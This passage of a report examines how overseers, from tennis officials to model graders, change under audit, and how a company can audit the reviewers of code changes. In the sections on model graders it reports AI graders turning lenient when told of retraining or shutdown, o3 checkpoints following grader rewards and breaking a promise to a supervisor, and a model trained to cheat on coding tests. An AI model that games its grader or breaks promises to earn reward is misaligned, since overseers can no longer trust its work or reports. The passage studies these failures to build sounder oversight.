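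When each 90-day window closes, the company can check whether any rise in faults showed up first in the fast signals. If it did not, the company should add some of the missed faults to a new group of anchors and report that group separately. The original anchors should stay unchanged so that the company can still compare the grader's results on them from year to year.

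## How overseers change when they are audited

Auditing an overseer can cause drift, because people who expect to be checked often decide differently. They may take more care, which improves their discrimination. They may also move their threshold to avoid whichever mistake the auditor is more likely to expose, or shift effort from other cases to the ones the auditor scores.

Suppose people review the company's 10,000 monthly changes, with the same results as the model grader, and the company announces an audit. The first two responses might look like this:

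| | Faults caught (of 600) | Sound changes blocked (of 9,400) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 330 | 670 | 1.59 |
| More care | 378 | 446 | 2.00 |
| Lower threshold | 399 | 1,145 | 1.59 |

Reviewers with the lower threshold catch 69 more faults but block 475 more sound changes, or about 6.9 for each extra fault, and they are no better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. An auditor who scored only the catch rate would still rate them highest.

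Reviewers can shift effort to the audited work without catching more faults overall. Suppose 120 of the 600 faults are in the payment system, and the company audits only that system. Reviewers might now catch 90 of those 120 faults (75%) but only 240 of the other 480 (50%). The audit would show a catch rate of 75%, although reviewers would still catch 330 of the 600 faults (55%), the same number as before.

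### Tennis officials

Professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls in March 2006. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where balls landed at some earlier tournaments, so Almog and colleagues could check officials' calls in 109 men's matches without review and compare them with calls in 589 matches with it. When review had overturned a call, they recovered the original from challenge records.

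According to the November 2026 version of the study, officials became more willing to call close balls in. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Neither change is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.052 and p = 0.26). The difference between the two sides of the line is significant, at 14.5 points when it includes balls up to 40 mm inside the line (p = 0.034). It fell to 10.2 points and was no longer significant when the researchers used only tournaments observed both with and without review.

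Officials had a good reason to prefer wrongly calling a ball in to wrongly calling it out. When review overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is settled. An "out" call has already stopped play, so if review overturns it, the umpire must decide in front of the crowd whether to award the point or replay it.

Calls within a match fit this explanation. Officials called more of the later close balls in after review overturned an "out" call, and fewer in after it overturned an "in" call. The shift after an overturned "out" call was larger by 8.9 points per reversal (p = 0.032).

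Knowing that the cameras would catch their mistakes doesn't seem to have made officials careless. Within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review (standard error 0.8). It fell by 2.3 percentage points on shots other than serves and hardly changed on serves, which travel nearly twice as fast. Officials may have taken more care where care could help, but the data don't measure effort. On serves within 20 mm of the line, where the ball is hardest to see, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

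Earlier versions of the study put more weight on accuracy. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reported that mistakes had fallen by 8% overall. The new version reports a 1.1-point fall, which is also about 8% of the original error rate, but Almog and colleagues now treat it as statistically uncertain. They present the change in the kind of error as their main finding.

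#### What the shift does to the value of review

Almog and colleagues also calculated how the officials' response affects what review is worth. These are the errors per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line:

| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls |
|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| With review, before corrections | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| With review, after corrections | 4.10 | 4.92 |

Review corrected 33.8% of the wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of the wrong "out" calls. An organiser who applied those percentages to the officials' old errors would have expected 10.20 errors to remain, but only 9.02 did. If both kinds of error do equal harm and correcting them has no drawbacks, review is worth about 32% more than the organiser expected.

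The mix of errors also differs from that forecast, with 0.39 more wrong "in" calls and 1.57 fewer wrong "out" calls. The officials' response therefore reduces the value of review if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times (1.57 / 0.39) the harm of a wrong "out" call. Even then, free review is better than none because it leaves fewer errors of both kinds. But an organiser who had to pay for the cameras could approve the purchase based on the forecast and reject it after accounting for the officials' response.

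The company would face the same problem if it let developers appeal blocked changes. Human reviewers might start approving doubtful changes to avoid being publicly overruled, and a forecast based on their old decisions would miss the extra faults.

### Baseball's first season of challenges

Lee and colleagues fitted the curve described earlier, from which an umpire's threshold and discrimination can be read, at each edge of the strike zone:

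log-odds of a strike call = (d + α) / σ

Here d is the pitch's distance inside the edge of the automated zone, α is how far outside that edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and σ is how gradually calls change from ball to strike. Lee and colleagues projected the 2015–2025 trends in α and σ forward a year and compared the projections with the 2026 season.

In 2026, umpires moved their strike zone closer to the automated one by drawing in the bottom and both sides, but not the top. The sharpness of every edge stayed close to trend, so there was no sign that umpires' judgment of pitches had improved more than the trend.

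The mix of umpires' errors changed, as it had in tennis. Measured against the 2026 zone, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of four-seam fastballs just outside it, down from an average of 41.9% in earlier seasons. They called balls on about 15% of four-seam fastballs just inside it in both periods, but for changeups, which are slower, that rate rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. Some of the earlier "errors" were correct under the old rules, and these figures can't separate the effect of review from that of the new zone.

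Individual corrections had a clearer but shorter effect. Lee and colleagues compared the calls umpires made after a challenged call was overturned with those they made after one was upheld. When a ruling showed that an umpire's zone had been too tight on one edge, the umpire widened that edge for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). Umpires also seemed to narrow an edge that had been too wide, but this could be chance (p = 0.145). The other edges didn't move detectably.

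Neither adjustment was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game. The intervals were too wide to rule out a small lasting effect, and players' choices about what to challenge could have affected the comparison. Still, a company that shows reviewers their mistakes should test the reviewers again on a later day, because improvement within a session may not last.

Review also left one old bias in place. Umpires still used their widest strike zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and their tightest when the batter had two strikes and no balls. The gap between star batters and others narrowed, however.

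### Basketball referees after publicity

In May 2007, Price and Wolfers' finding of racial bias among basketball referees became front-page news. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, examined whether referees changed afterwards. They estimated how many more fouls per 48 minutes a player received from a crew entirely of another race than from a crew entirely of the player's own. The 2014 working version by Pope and colleagues gives these figures:

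| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls per 48 minutes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

The middle row shows that the bias continued in new data until the publicity, whereas a chance result would probably have faded. The bias then vanished, but the evidence for this fall is weaker. The fall was 0.230 fouls (standard error 0.130), which is significant only at the 10% level.

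The researchers looked for signs that the league had caused the change. Eleven of the 66 regular referees stopped working or worked much less, but they had been no more biased than the others. The share of mixed-race crews did not rise after 2007. League administrators said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives because of it.

The working paper concluded that referees had most likely corrected themselves. The published abstract of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious and lists pressure from the league and changes in players' behaviour as other possible causes. The cause is also uncertain in Parsons and colleagues' disputed finding that umpires' bias appeared only where monitoring was weak.

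If publicity did change the referees' behavior, the original study was out of date once people had read it. A company that publishes a finding about its reviewers should therefore measure them again before relying on the old figure.

### Pollution auditors in India

Unlike sports officials, who gain little from a wrong call, environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a strong reason to report false readings, because the factories they inspected chose and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

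The experiment covered 473 industrial plants, about half of them chosen at random for new rules. Under those rules, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

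The experiment tested the new rules together, so we can't tell how much the repeated measurements would have achieved alone. The easiest part for the company to copy is the reviewers' independence. A team that wants to release its coding agent quickly should not choose the people who review its code or decide whether they get more work.

### Model graders

A model grader with fixed weights and a fixed prompt can't learn from one audit to the next. But it might recognise audit cases and judge them differently. The company might also retrain it on audit results, or choose it because it scored well in an audit.

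#### Recognising audit cases

There is no good direct evidence on whether model graders judge more carefully when they recognise an audit. Models can often recognise tests when asked, as GPT-5.2 did with nearly all the traditional test conversations in OpenAI's deployment study. That doesn't show that a grader would notice an audit without being asked, or that noticing would change its verdict.

The closest evidence concerns graders that were told the consequences of their verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. Each model judged every response under four prompts. One was neutral, and the others each added a sentence stating one of three consequences: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

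The graders tended to become more lenient. In the largest change across 72 comparisons, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 23.3% of subtly harmful responses instead of 33.1%, which probably overstates the typical effect. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of the 72 comparisons as lenient, but that includes comparisons with no change.

Some of the change in overseers' behavior is clearly a change in their threshold for flagging. When Qwen2.5-72B was told that low scores would lead to retraining, the share of subtly harmful responses it flagged fell from 38.7% to 32.7%, and the share of good responses it flagged fell from 10.0% to 7.3%. Its ability to distinguish the two stayed about the same (d′ of about 1.0), while its threshold for flagging rose (c from 0.78 to 0.95).

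A keyword search of 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. An auditor should therefore compare verdicts with and without a sentence stating the consequences, rather than rely on a grader's stated reasons. The company should also use the same prompt in audits as in daily use, since even one extra sentence could move the grader's threshold.

#### Retraining on audit results

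If a company retrains its grader on audit results, the grader could learn to find more faults, or it could learn to predict what auditors will say. A grader that predicts the auditors' judgments would also repeat their mistakes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured a similar tendency in models that graders were scoring. The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developer intends whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

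The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is:

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. Teaching the model only about the grader's preferences would not have worked, because it might have treated them as the users' preferences too.

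Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. It changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

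Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, describes a simpler case. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

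The researchers tested the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap on one style choice was 86 points for this model and 33 for the original. For a second model, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

The main result comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the released o3 also had safety training. The study tested models whose work was being graded, not models doing the grading. The result is still a reason for caution, because a company that used reinforcement learning to make its grader match auditors' verdicts would be putting the grader in the same position as those o3 versions.

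Medical studies have found related problems. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on scores from judges who had a rubric. Those judges preferred the trained model, but judges without the rubric rated its answers lower for factual correctness. In another study, a model learned to delay urgent instructions, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points by adding other advice. It then did worse than the untrained model on criteria that physicians had kept out of training.

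#### Choosing a grader by its audit score

Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a team can have the same effect without retraining anything, by trying many prompts and keeping the one that scores highest, since that score will be partly due to luck. Suppose the company tests 20 prompts for its grader on separate samples of 100 faulty changes, and every prompt has a true catch rate of 55%. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 64%.

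A fresh set of cases would remove this error, but selection may still favour graders that share the auditors' blind spots. If the auditors overlook a certain kind of security fault, a grader that flags it will seem to raise false alarms and will lose to one that doesn't. There is no good direct evidence on how often this happens when companies choose graders. The later outcomes in the company's 90-day window are the best protection, because they don't depend on what the auditors noticed.

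### Audit designs that resist adaptation

#### Choose cases after the decision

Reviewers can't be more careful with audited cases if nobody has chosen those cases yet. The company should draw the audit sample at random, and only after reviewers have recorded their final decisions. It can still audit some kinds of change more often than others, as long as every kind has some chance of selection.

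Auditing randomly selected decisions takes more resources than auditing a fixed list, because the company has to keep full evidence for every decision and its engineers will spend some of their time on routine changes where they find nothing. Random selection also does little to stop reviewers' thresholds from shifting, because they can become stricter or more lenient on everything.

#### Score both errors by their cost

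To discourage shifts in threshold, the company can charge reviewers for both kinds of mistake:

cost = r × misses + false alarms

r is how many times more harm a miss does than a false alarm. With the earlier value of 5.4, the reviewers' cost before the audit is 2,128. More care reduces it to 1,645, while the lower threshold raises it to 2,230. A score based on the catch rate would have rewarded both.

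The company has to choose r before it sees the results, and it has to check blocked changes to count the false alarms. If r is wrong, reviewers will move to the wrong threshold, but leaving r out still implicitly chooses a value for it. Tennis officials also faced unequal consequences for different errors, because replaying a point was awkward and not because anyone had decided which error was worse.

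#### Add seeded cases

A seeded case, such as one of Anthropic's planted commands, is a case with a known answer that the company places unmarked among an overseer's ordinary work. The auditor knows the right answer immediately and can test for harms too rare to appear in a random sample.

Seeding takes up reviewers' time and can change how they review. Suppose one person reviews 1,000 changes a month, of which 60 are faulty. Measuring that person's catch rate to within 10 points takes about 95 faulty seeds. Adding them all in one month would raise the share of faulty changes from 6% to 14%, which might shift the reviewer's threshold. Adding eight a month would raise the share only to 6.7%, but the company would have to wait a year for the result.

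The company must also keep approved seeds out of live software. It should build seeds from real past faults where it can, because reviewers may learn to recognise invented ones. They could then catch every seed while missing ordinary faults, so the company should compare the catch rate on seeds with the rate on randomly checked changes.

Seeds can come in pairs, with one edit that should change the verdict and one that shouldn't. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model judges on small edits of both kinds. On scales from 0 to 1, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when they should but only 0.319 for changing it when they should. A company that seeded only edits that shouldn't change the verdict would have thought these judges were excellent.

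#### Keep some outcomes out of training

The company should set aside a random part of its trusted answers and never use them to train or choose a grader. If it has 500 known faulty changes, it might set aside 100, which is enough to measure a catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. This leaves a fifth less material for training. Developers also can't see which of the reserved cases their grader got wrong, so they can't use those cases to fix it.

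Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that even a locked set of cases stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions, and that replacing the cases does not by itself solve the problem. They recommend basing release decisions on cases that played no part in choosing between candidates, or setting rules in advance that limit feedback from repeated tests. People who assess the new system should not know which system produced each output or how the judge scored it.

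#### Compare announced and unannounced checks

A company can measure how much its reviewers adapt to audits by telling them on randomly chosen days that it will check that day's decisions, and making the same checks unannounced on other days. If catches and false alarms are both higher on announced days, reviewers have lowered their threshold for flagging. If only catches are higher, they are probably taking more care.

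The comparison takes a lot of work with human reviewers. Distinguishing a 55% catch rate from a 65% one takes about 370 faulty changes of each kind, or 6,200 ordinary changes if the company has to find the faults by checking everything. The comparison also understates the full effect of auditing, because reviewers know that an unannounced check is possible on any day. To estimate the full effect, the company would need outcomes from before it started auditing.

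A model grader is easier to test than a human reviewer, because it can judge the same change twice in separate sessions, with and without a sentence announcing the audit. If the two verdicts differ on 15% of faulty changes, about 110 faulty changes are enough to detect a 10-point difference in how often the grader rejects them. The test also needs sound changes, or the company could mistake a greater tendency to reject changes for better judgment.

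### Fairness and consent for human raters

Secretly checking human raters raises questions that secretly checking a fixed model doesn't. Before raters start work, the company should tell them that it will plant cases and recheck decisions, what it will record, and whether the results can affect their pay. It doesn't have to say which cases or when, so raters can agree to the practice without learning enough to defeat it.

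Consent is weaker when someone would lose their job for refusing, so the company should also limit how it uses the results. Almog and colleagues report that tennis officials' Hawk-Eye figures did not count toward their evaluations for the first couple of years. The company could likewise use the results only for training in the first months, while it finds the errors in its own answers.

Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists read the same transcripts and applied the same guidelines. Their agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered was only slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which specialist supplied the answer. A human rater whose accuracy is measured this way should be able to see the disputed case, explain the decision, and have it judged by someone else who doesn't know the rater's name.

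A few hundred checked changes are also too few to rank ordinary reviewers, so cutting someone's pay over a catch rate based on them would mostly punish bad luck. The company should set a minimum number of cases in advance and adjust for how hard each reviewer's changes are.

To keep the checks fair to raters, the company should pay them for the time they spend on planted cases and leave those cases out of any speed target. If the work involves distressing material, each planted case exposes raters to more of it, so rechecking real decisions is better where possible.

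Pope and colleagues leave open whether telling referees about their bias privately would have worked as well as front-page coverage. A company should try private feedback first, because publishing individual results could harm people over a difference that later turns out to be due to chance. It should also record who leaves after the audits begin. Almog and colleagues note that the people who most dislike being corrected may quit, and an auditor who looked only at those who stayed would misjudge how the original group responded.
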